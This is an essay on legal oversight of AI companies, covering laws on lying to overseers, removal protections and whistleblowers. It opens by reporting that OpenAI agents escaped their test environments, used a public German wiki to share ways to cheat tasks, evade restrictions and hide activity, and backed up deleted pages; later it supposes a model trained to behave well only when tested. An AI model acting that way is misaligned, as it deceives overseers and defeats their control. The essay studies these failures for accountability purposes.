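Members of a safety team have no inspection right of this kind. They see what their jobs and computer accounts allow, and a manager can change both. Outside evaluators have whatever access they negotiate. When METR (2026) investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, the evaluators wrote that they "appreciated OpenAI's willingness" to share broader sets of data, whereas an inspector general would not have to rely on such willingness.

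### The German wiki

In spring 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, began using a little-visited German website for programmers as a message board. Anyone can edit the site, DseWiki. Willison dates the first test edits on a related wiki page to May 11 and the first posts on DseWiki to May 24. The agents made more than 15,000 edits. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that the agents exchanged ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

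Two outsiders found the activity in late August: Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now does AI research. According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), they had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. They were searching the open web for signs of stray agents, and this swarm had left its messages in public, about half of them under names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The search would have found nothing if the agents had used a private server.

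Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into the broader pattern but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. After the Reuters story, the company confirmed the incident but did not say in its statement what it had known or when, so it is also unclear whether the directors had heard.

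The evaluators OpenAI invited in that August investigated only the period from June 26 to July 13, so they left out the agents' use of message boards from May onward. Casar (2026) complained about this omission in a letter to Altman. METR itself listed as an open question whether the breach was part of a broader pattern.

Members of Congress had come closer. They did not know the wiki existed, but a full answer to their questions should have included it. On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions about the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked how often the models involved, or related ones, had reached the open internet without permission during training or testing. They also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events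 the company had disclosed to anyone.

OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar wrote two days later that a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but neither described nor counted them. The phrase could refer to the wiki or, equally, to a different message board that agents had built in May inside a software storage system OpenAI runs. The members could not compel OpenAI to answer because they were in the minority. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that getting AI executives under oath depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. A subpoena for records on the same subjects would very likely have exposed the wiki.

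Congress lacked more than information. By August it had a good question, but the people asking it didn't have the votes to compel an answer. They knew to ask only because Hugging Face had announced in July that someone had broken into its systems. Between May and July, while the agents were filling the wiki, nobody in Congress had any reason to ask.

No American law required OpenAI to report the incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told her that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. The European Union's AI Act may have required a report, because it requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and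 promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the deadlines as five days after the company becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to regulators, and the public does not see them.

A dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into either category. Which one applies may depend on edits that seemed to tamper with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that these edits amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report on the wiki, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. The Commission would not say when the report had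 arrived. If it arrived before August 31, OpenAI had told European regulators about an incident that it omitted or did not explain in its reply to members of Congress.

OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behavior. On September 16 it published one, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on concerning behavior from the previous six months. It also began a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. This is a real improvement on silence, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can narrow or drop it without breaking any law.

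Even under a binding duty to inform, an overseer would have learned only what the responsible people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using the message board in the storage system. The leaders who handled a security incident there on July 5 did not know that the board existed. They restarted the tests, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. If those leaders had reported honestly to an overseer on July 5, they would still have left out the most important fact, the existence of the board. An overseer with the powers of the CIA's inspector general could have gone directly to the team that had seen it.

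## Is it a crime to lie to the people overseeing an AI company?

Lying to an AI company's directors, or to evaluators the company has invited in, is usually not a federal crime. Knowingly lying to a congressional investigation about a secret government program is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The difference is smaller in practice, because prosecutors have seldom charged officials who lied about secret programs.

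### Three federal crimes

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, on false statements, is the broadest of the three laws and does not require an oath. A prosecutor must prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew it and meant to deceive, and that the subject was within the jurisdiction of some branch of the federal government. The statement must also be material, meaning it could have influenced the decision, whether or not it did. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) gives the maximum fine as $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. Hiding a fact can also violate section 1001, but only if the speaker had a legal duty to reveal it.

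Section 1001 is narrower for Congress than for federal agencies. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that a federal court was not a "department or agency" under the law at the time, and the same reasoning seemed to exclude Congress. The False Statements Accountability Act of 1996 restored the ban on false statements to Congress, but only for administrative matters, such as procurement and required filings, and for investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional office. A letter from a few members acting on their own probably doesn't qualify, so a false reply to Greg Casar's August 2026 letter about the Hugging Face breach probably would not have violated section 1001.

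Perjury under section 1621 requires an oath or a written declaration under penalty of perjury. The person must willfully state something material that he or she does not believe. The prosecutor needs two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and solid corroboration. The maximum sentence is again five years.

A misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. The Supreme Court established this in 1973 in the case of Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. Bronston was under oath when a lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one for about six months, which was true, but did not mention that he had once had one himself. The Court threw out his conviction because the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. In *Perjury by Omission*, the American University law professor Ira Robbins proposes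 that Congress make it a crime to give intentionally incomplete answers under oath.

Section 1505, which prohibits obstruction, covers some of these evasions. The defendant must know of a pending agency proceeding or congressional inquiry and "corruptly" try to impede it. In 1991 an appeals court ruled that "corruptly" was too vague to cover lies to Congress, and reversed the convictions of John Poindexter, one of Reagan's national security advisers. Since 1996 the word has expressly included making a misleading statement or withholding information for an improper purpose. The maximum sentence is also five years. Destroying evidence carries up to 20 years under another section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Congress* (2010). An executive could therefore face a longer sentence for deleting an incident's logs to keep them from a committee than for lying about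 the incident.

### Helms, George and Clapper

Richard Helms ran the CIA from 1966 to 1973. In 1973 a senator asked him whether the agency had passed money to opponents of Salvador Allende, the Marxist president of Chile. Helms answered, "No, sir," although it had. In 1977 the Justice Department charged him with two misdemeanor counts of failing to answer "fully, completely and accurately", according to Time's *Helms Makes a Deal*. His lawyer had warned that a defense against more serious charges would require Helms to reveal national secrets, and the attorney general took the warning seriously.

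Helms pleaded no contest. He told the judge that he had sworn to keep certain secrets and had been trying to find his way through a difficult situation. The judge told him he stood before the court "in disgrace and shame", then fined him $2,000 and suspended a two-year sentence. Outside, his lawyer said Helms would wear the conviction "like a badge of honor", Time reported. Senator Frank Church, whose committee had investigated the CIA's work in Chile, complained of a double standard for important people.

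Clair George's case went to trial. As head of the CIA's clandestine operations, he testified to two congressional committees in October 1986 that he did not know who was behind the Contra supply flights, which a shootdown had exposed days earlier. He had known for more than a year that Oliver North was involved. The Independent Counsel's *United States v. Clair E. George* describes how investigators showed this. Alan Fiers, a subordinate, testified that George had ordered him to cut a passage from the opening statement because it would draw attention to the White House. The FBI found George's fingerprints on a draft of the page with the passage crossed out.

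The prosecution still took two trials. Lawyers and the judge spent more than 80 hours in hearings on how to handle classified material. The first jury, in the summer of 1992, could not agree on any of the nine counts. In December a second jury deliberated for nearly 11 days, convicted George of two counts of lying to Congress and acquitted him of five, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Official Is Convicted on Two Perjury Charges* (1992) reported. He faced up to ten years in prison. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him on December 24, before sentencing.

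At an open hearing of the Senate intelligence committee in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question in advance. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Clapper called his answer the "least untruthful" he could give, and later said he had misunderstood the question.

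The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argued that Clapper had not really lied to the committee, because its members already knew the true answer, but had misled the public with the committee's acquiescence. This is a reasonable moral point but only a partial legal defense, because a statement can be material even if it fools nobody. Still, a prosecutor would have had trouble proving that Clapper meant to deceive people who knew the facts. The Justice Department never charged him, and the five-year deadline for doing so passed in March 2018, as the Washington Examiner's *James Clapper avoids charges for ‘clearly erroneous’ surveillance testimony* noted.

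### How much does this deter?

Over the previous seven decades, prosecutors had won fewer than a dozen cases against witnesses who lied to Congress, according to Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013). The article draws on a study by a former congressional aide and prosecutor, who blamed a lack of political will and resources and said members questioned witnesses so poorly that the record could seldom support a charge.

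The law may deter lying even though few people are convicted. Witnesses prepare with lawyers, and many presumably tell the truth partly because lying is a crime. But a senior intelligence official who looked at these three cases would expect a small fine, a pardon or no charge. As with spending violations, the president's Justice Department normally decides whether to prosecute, and George's lie had protected the White House.

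Private citizens have less protection. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in November 2018 to making false statements to a Senate committee about a real estate project in Russia. He received two months for the lie, to run alongside a longer sentence for other crimes. In January 2019 a grand jury indicted Roger Stone, the unnamed operative in Borden and Armstrong (2019), *Political Operative Indicted for Lying to Congress*. A jury convicted Stone, but Trump commuted his 40-month prison sentence before it began. Roger Clemens, a baseball pitcher accused of lying to a House committee about steroids, was acquitted in 2012 after an earlier mistrial.

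The Justice Department has recently become more willing to investigate and charge witnesses, mostly people at odds with the administration. Farella Braun + Martel's *Catch-1001*, a law firm's sharply critical commentary from June 2026, describes an investigation of Jerome Powell's testimony about the Federal Reserve's building renovation. In March 2026 a judge blocked the investigation's subpoenas after finding no reason to suspect a lie. Prosecutors also charged James Comey, a former FBI director, in September 2025, but a judge dismissed the case two months later because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. CBS News' *2 ex-FBI officials charged with lying to Congress about Hunter Biden laptop* reports that in October 2026 the department charged two former FBI officials over what they had told Congress about the bureau's work on Hunter Biden.

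An AI company's risk of prosecution may therefore depend on how well it gets along with the administration. A company on good terms might get away with a false answer, while one that has fought the government, as Anthropic did over its Pentagon contract, might worry that prosecutors would treat an honest mistake as a lie.

Either company would be safer saying less. The maximum sentence for refusing to answer a committee's subpoena is a fifth of the maximum for lying, and a vague answer to a voluntary request carries hardly any legal risk, so the law probably does more to discourage outright lies than to encourage useful answers.

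### When the listener works for the company, or was invited in

Officers of a Delaware company owe it fiduciary duties, which means they must act loyally and carefully in its interests, so they may not mislead the board about something important to its decisions. In 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, sue its former chief executive for not telling the board about a proposal that could have greatly increased his pay after a merger he was negotiating. A successful plaintiff can win damages or a court order, but nobody goes to prison for breaching a fiduciary duty. More often the board just dismisses the officer, as OpenAI's directors briefly did in 2023 after concluding that Sam Altman had not been candid with them.

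A manager who lies to the company's own safety team has even less to fear. Managers owe their duties to the company rather than to the team, so the usual remedy is internal discipline. If the manager's superiors wanted information kept from the safety team, they have no reason to punish the lie.

An outside evaluator that is lied to can sue for breach of contract if its contract requires truthful answers. It can also sue for fraud, but it has to show that it relied on the lie and suffered a loss. An unpaid evaluator like METR would have trouble putting a figure on that loss, because the main harm would be to its reputation after it published a reassuring report that was wrong.

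Federal wire fraud law doesn't fill this gap. It requires a scheme to take money or property, or to deprive someone of "honest services", which the Supreme Court has limited to bribes and kickbacks. If the company used the misleading report to sell shares, investors might have a fraud claim over their money, but that claim would not protect the evaluation itself.

The parties also cannot create a perjury offense by contract. A company might give an evaluator an attestation, a formal statement that some fact is true, and add the words "under penalty of perjury". Those words carry a criminal penalty only where a federal statute or rule calls for a sworn statement, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

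### When the criminal law does reach company staff

The federal offenses apply to the same employees when they answer questions from a federal agency or in a congressional committee's investigation. For example, a knowingly false answer to the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 questions about AI partnerships would have violated section 1001. The company can be prosecuted too. Courts have convicted corporations of making false statements, though rarely if ever of perjury.

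People who agree to deceive a federal agency can also be guilty of conspiring to defraud the United States, even if they were not after money. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to this and other crimes in 2017. Its engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and reduced a diesel car's pollution only during them. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who helped hide the scheme from regulators, was sentenced to seven years in prison. If a federal agency tested AI models and a company deliberately trained one to behave well only when it detected the test, prosecutors could bring a similar case. The company could not face the same charge for deceiving a private evaluator that ran the same test for its own purposes.

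### Why an accountant gets more protection than an evaluator

The law protects some private overseers from lies, including financial auditors. The company they examine pays them, and they often work in its offices and read its confidential files. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed a specific prohibition on misleading them. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes it unlawful for officers or directors of a company that issues securities, or anyone acting under their direction, to mislead its auditor in order to make its financial statements materially misleading.

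The Securities and Exchange Commission went further when it wrote Rule 13b2-2 to carry this out. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* requires only that the person "knew or should have known" that misleading the auditor could have this result. An executive can therefore break the rule without the deliberate intent that section 1001 requires. The SEC can seek fines and ask a court to bar the person from running a public company, and a willful violation can be a crime.

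Section 1517 of title 18 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to corruptly obstruct a federal agency's examination of a financial institution. METR's staff at Anthropic may be as close to the company's work as the bank supervisors Dario Amodei took as a model, but the law does not cover obstructing them, because METR is not a federal agency and Anthropic is not a financial institution.

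Congress prohibited misleading the auditors of public companies because those companies must file audited accounts and investors rely on them. Lying to a private party can also violate section 1001 if that party is doing the government's work. Courts have upheld convictions of doctors who sent false Medicare claims to private insurers, because the insurers were processing the claims for the government. No federal law requires a frontier developer to accept an embedded evaluator or gives the evaluator's findings an official use. METR could therefore have less legal protection from lies than the accountant who audits Anthropic's revenue, even if it read every internal document at the company.

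### One lie told to five people

Suppose an AI company's head of research knows that an agent escaped its test environment in May and reached the open internet. If someone asks about containment in July and the head of research replies, "No model has escaped its test environment," the legal consequences depend on who asked.

- A Senate committee conducting an authorized investigation. The reply is a false statement under section 1001. It is also perjury if the head of research was under oath, and probably obstruction as well. Each offense carries up to five years. The defense would argue about the meaning of "escaped", so the committee should have defined it in the question.
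- A federal testing body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Section 1001 very likely applies, because the testing is an official function even if the company was free to decline it. Obstruction is less certain, since a routine test may not count as a "proceeding".
- A director of the company. The head of research has probably breached a fiduciary duty, if senior enough to count as an officer, and has given the board good reason to dismiss him or her. The company could sue for any loss the lie caused, but the lie alone is not a federal crime.
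- The financial auditor of a public company. Rule 13b2-2 applies only if the lie could make the accounts materially misleading. It might, if the agent had damaged another business's systems and the company faced a large claim that it should have disclosed. If the escape cost nothing, the lie probably does not violate the rule.
- An embedded evaluator. The evaluator can end the agreement, sue if the contract covers the lie, and tell the public as far as the contract allows. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply if the escape was serious enough. No federal offense normally does, unless the head of research gave the answer knowing that the evaluator would pass it to a federal agency.

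The head of research commits none of the three federal crimes if he or she believes the reply is true. Prosecutors can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but ordinary ignorance is a defense, and in a large company it is often genuine. The OpenAI leaders who restarted testing in July 2026 did not know about the agents' message board, so if asked, they would have given an honest but wrong answer. The employees who could have corrected that answer would have had to contradict their own management.

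## What protects overseers and staff who report problems from being dismissed?

Employees who contradict management can be fired for it, and so can officials whose job is to look for problems. Removal protection is a rule that limits when, why or how an office-holder can be dismissed. American law has several levels of this protection, and since January 2025 the president and the courts have tested most of them.

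### Notice, fixed terms and cause

Inspectors general have the weakest protection from dismissal. The president may fire one for any reason, but since 1978 has had to tell Congress the reason, and since 2008 has had to do so 30 days in advance. In 2020 President Trump fired two inspectors general and explained only that he had lost confidence in them. Congress tightened the law in response in 2022, according to The Washington Times (2025). The statute, as quoted by Law & Crime, now requires the president to give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

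A fixed 15-year term protects the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The term is longer than any president can serve and cannot be renewed, so the holder doesn't have to seek reappointment. Only Congress can end the term early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty, and it has never done so.

Members of some commissions have had a third kind of protection, removal only for cause. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include a disagreement over policy.

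Most ordinary civil servants have similar protection. An agency may remove them only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). They can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes between federal employees and their agencies. The CIA is a large exception. Its director may dismiss any employee when the director considers it advisable in the interests of the United States, so CIA officers have hardly more job security than the staff of a private company.

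### How an intelligence employee can reach Congress

An intelligence officer who takes a classified complaint to a newspaper may be committing a crime. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives officers a lawful way to report an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern is a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation for reporting an urgent concern.

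The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may approach the committees directly. The employee must first give notice and must follow instructions for protecting the classified material.

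In the best-known complaint of this kind, an intelligence officer reported in August 2019 that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a group, found the complaint urgent and credible. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that the law did not cover it. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed but did not disclose its contents. The House committee subpoenaed it, and Congress received it before the end of September. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, one of the two dismissals that led to the 2022 amendment.

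Agencies may not retaliate against employees who use this route, including by revoking their security clearances, which would end most intelligence careers. The ban has also covered contractors since 2018. Enforcement is weak. An employee who alleges retaliation complains to an inspector general and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. The system therefore relies on inspectors general who are willing to displease powerful people.

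### The firings of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. One of them was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office could examine the military's secret programs.

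Storch and seven other fired inspectors general sued. Justice Department lawyers argued that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions". According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, they said the notice requirement was in a separate sentence of the law with "no grammatical connection" to his removal power. Judge Ana Reyes rejected this argument, writing in September 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law.

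She still refused to reinstate them. If she did, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and fire them again 30 days later, so in her view they had not suffered the irreparable harm needed to justify such an order. She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal power. When the case resumed in July 2026, a year and a half after the emails, none of the eight had received anything.

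Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that the Senate meanwhile confirmed new inspectors general for the CIA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would now oversee. Trump also replaced the acting heads of three other inspector general offices, including René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. It is unclear whether her complaint contributed to her replacement.

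That January Trump also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how counterterrorism programs, including classified ones, affect people's rights. This left the board with one member, too few to act formally. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

The law gives the board's members six-year terms but does not explicitly require cause to remove them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton found that Congress had still meant to protect them from removal without cause, and he issued a permanent injunction. The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit in *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the appeals court put the case on hold that October to wait for the Supreme Court. The case was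 still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) urged the judges to side with the two members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and what it leaves standing

The case that held up both lawsuits concerned the FTC. In March 2025 Trump fired commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

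On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. The Court reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, so officials who use that power act on the president's behalf. If the president could not remove them, the majority argued, voters could not hold the president responsible for what they do. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners for 90 years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the early evidence is much more mixed than the majority admitted.

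The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The day after the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court declined to hear the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. Civil servants can still appeal to the board, but the president can now dismiss its members.

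Several protections survived, at least for now. In a separate decision the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". It ruled that the administration had fired a governor without giving her a proper chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Comptroller General should be safe too, since GAO belongs to Congress and does not exercise the president's power.

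The Court did not decide what happens to lower-ranking officers and civil servants. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had fired by email. She says she was fired because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and an opponent of Trump. Furman rejected the government's claim that the Constitution let it ignore the civil service law. In December another judge let a similar lawsuit by an immigration judge go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

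The privacy board may have a better case than the FTC did. The Court left open whether Congress can protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", and it described executive power mainly as enforcing the law against private parties by making binding rules, judging cases and suing people. The privacy board reads files, interviews officials and writes reports, and does none of those things. The government can answer that the board is part of the executive branch and that advising on secret programs is as much the president's business as running them.

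The same argument might help protect other overseers, since most of them only look and report. It offers inspectors general less protection. The notice rule never limited the president's reasons for firing them, so *Slaughter* does not directly strike it down. But government lawyers have argued that the notice rule is unconstitutional too.

### Is a protection worth having if it restores nobody?

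The 2022 amendment did not prevent any of the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025. It did not lead to a real explanation either, because the stated reason, "changing priorities", could apply to anyone. A skeptic could fairly say that the amendment restrains only presidents who would have behaved well without it.

Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump fired as inspector general of the Interior Department, disagrees. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, a statement released after the ruling, he argued that official recognition of the violation matters in "a nation of laws". Reyes could find the firings unlawful without working out why Trump had ordered them, because Congress had spelled out what the president had to do. A fired official who has to prove a bad motive faces a much harder case, especially when the evidence is classified.

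The 30 days also give Congress time to object before an inspector general leaves. This helps only if Congress is willing to object, and in 2025 the Senate soon began confirming replacements. Some presidents have probably also kept an inspector general who irritated them to avoid writing the letter, but there is no way to count those cases.

The inspectors general's offices also stayed open. Hundreds of auditors and investigators kept their jobs and their open cases, and the law required any acting replacement to come from within an inspector general's office. No such rule protected OpenAI's superalignment team when the company dissolved it in 2024.

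Judges sometimes reinstate fired officials. In 2026 one permanently blocked the firing of three members of the board that supervises Puerto Rico's finances, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump’s Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings* (2026). So the failure to reinstate the inspectors general had a lot to do with how little protection their own statute gave them, since Judge Reyes could have returned them to office for thirty days at most.

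### Working at will

Employees of American AI companies normally work at will, meaning the company can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, presumes this arrangement unless a contract sets different terms.

A company may not fire people because of their race or sex, or for reporting a violation of the law, and some states have begun to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. But many serious safety concerns do not involve a crime. A researcher who thinks that a test environment is too leaky, or that a model is going into internal use too soon, often has no violation of the law to report.

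Dismissal can also be very expensive for the employee, since AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that vest over several years. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used its exit papers to threaten former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticize the company. It dropped the practice after *Vox* reported on it.

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its superalignment team, a month earlier. He had sent directors a memo criticizing the company's security, and he later said the company had told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, the official charge was leaking, because he had shared a safety planning document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his complaints had led to his departure. No independent party examined the two accounts.

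### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI and its safety staff had a similar dispute two years later. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Early reports said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an unnamed outside AI safety organization.

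The researchers responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company defended itself publicly on October 9. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both versions. Korbak wrote that he had been told the problem was the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. "Talking to METR" was his job, he said, and nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI models do and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

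OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the company cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say what the three had shared or which policy they had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can sincerely try to help an evaluator and still send a file that the rules did not allow. Government agencies also punish people for sharing files without permission. The whistleblower law protects an intelligence officer who takes a complaint to an inspector general, but not one who emails the same documents to a think tank. OpenAI would be entitled to dismiss someone who carelessly exposed secrets, and outsiders cannot rule out that this happened.

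The people who judged whether Korbak had told METR too much worked for the company METR was investigating, and nobody outside the company's control could decide the matter. Korbak was given a short explanation and could respond publicly on X. A federal prosecutor in his place would have been entitled to written notice of the charge and a chance to answer it, and could have gone to court if denied these, as Comey did.

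The three researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's internal and external messages about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They are hardly neutral, and nobody has published a survey of the colleagues who stayed, but the fear is reasonable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) says the underlying dispute was over how staff can work with outside evaluators. Those evaluators learn a great deal from talking to employees. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong will probably say less than the rules allow, to be safe.

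### Caputo's proposal for protected safety teams

Two years before these dismissals, Caputo (2024), a legal researcher at Oxford, suggested in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that safety staff be given some of the protections of an independent agency. Caputo started from a weakness in OpenAI's rules. At the time, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and membership rotated every year. The rules listed no protection against removal. The directors were therefore relying on the chief executive's appointees to warn them when the chief executive was taking too much risk.

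Caputo proposed three changes:

- members of both groups would have removal protection;
- the board would have to ratify appointments, where before it was only consulted;
- the company would set aside money for the groups that did not depend on its continued growth, so that members could oppose management without endangering their own pay.

Caputo borrowed the design from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and which funds itself from interest on government securities. *Slaughter* has since removed protection from dismissal at his other main example, the FTC. This weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because the Court objected that independent officials escape the control of a president whom the public elected, and nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. Caputo had already written that the executive branch at least serves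 the public, while a company's interest in profit can conflict with everyone else's interest in safety.

He acknowledged that protected safety staff would slow decisions down and that money spent on them could not go toward useful products. He also thought that companies would still need outside regulation, and he doubted that any internal institution was certain to remain effective, given how quickly Sam Altman had returned after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

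Caputo said less about enforcement. The board is the obvious enforcer, since it could require its approval before anyone dismissed a member of the safety team. If such a rule had covered the three researchers in October 2026, OpenAI's managers would have had to show the directors their evidence first. The directors might well have agreed with the managers, but they could also have called METR and asked what Korbak had sent.

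A court could enforce the protection if the company wrote it into employment contracts. Each contract would define cause for dismissal narrowly and could send disputes to an outside arbitrator. American courts rarely order a private employer to rehire someone under a contract, so a researcher who won would usually get money, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The inspectors general faced a similar limit. A promise of several years' pay and all unvested shares would still help by making the researcher less afraid of losing the job, even if it did not make the company more reluctant to fire.

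The contract could also copy the inspector general's notice rule. Before dismissing a senior safety researcher, the company would have to send its specific reasons to the board and any embedded evaluator, and let the researcher attach a reply. This would take little effort and would not stop a company from dismissing someone who leaked secrets. A company could ignore the rule, as Trump ignored the 2022 amendment, but the breach would be just as obvious.

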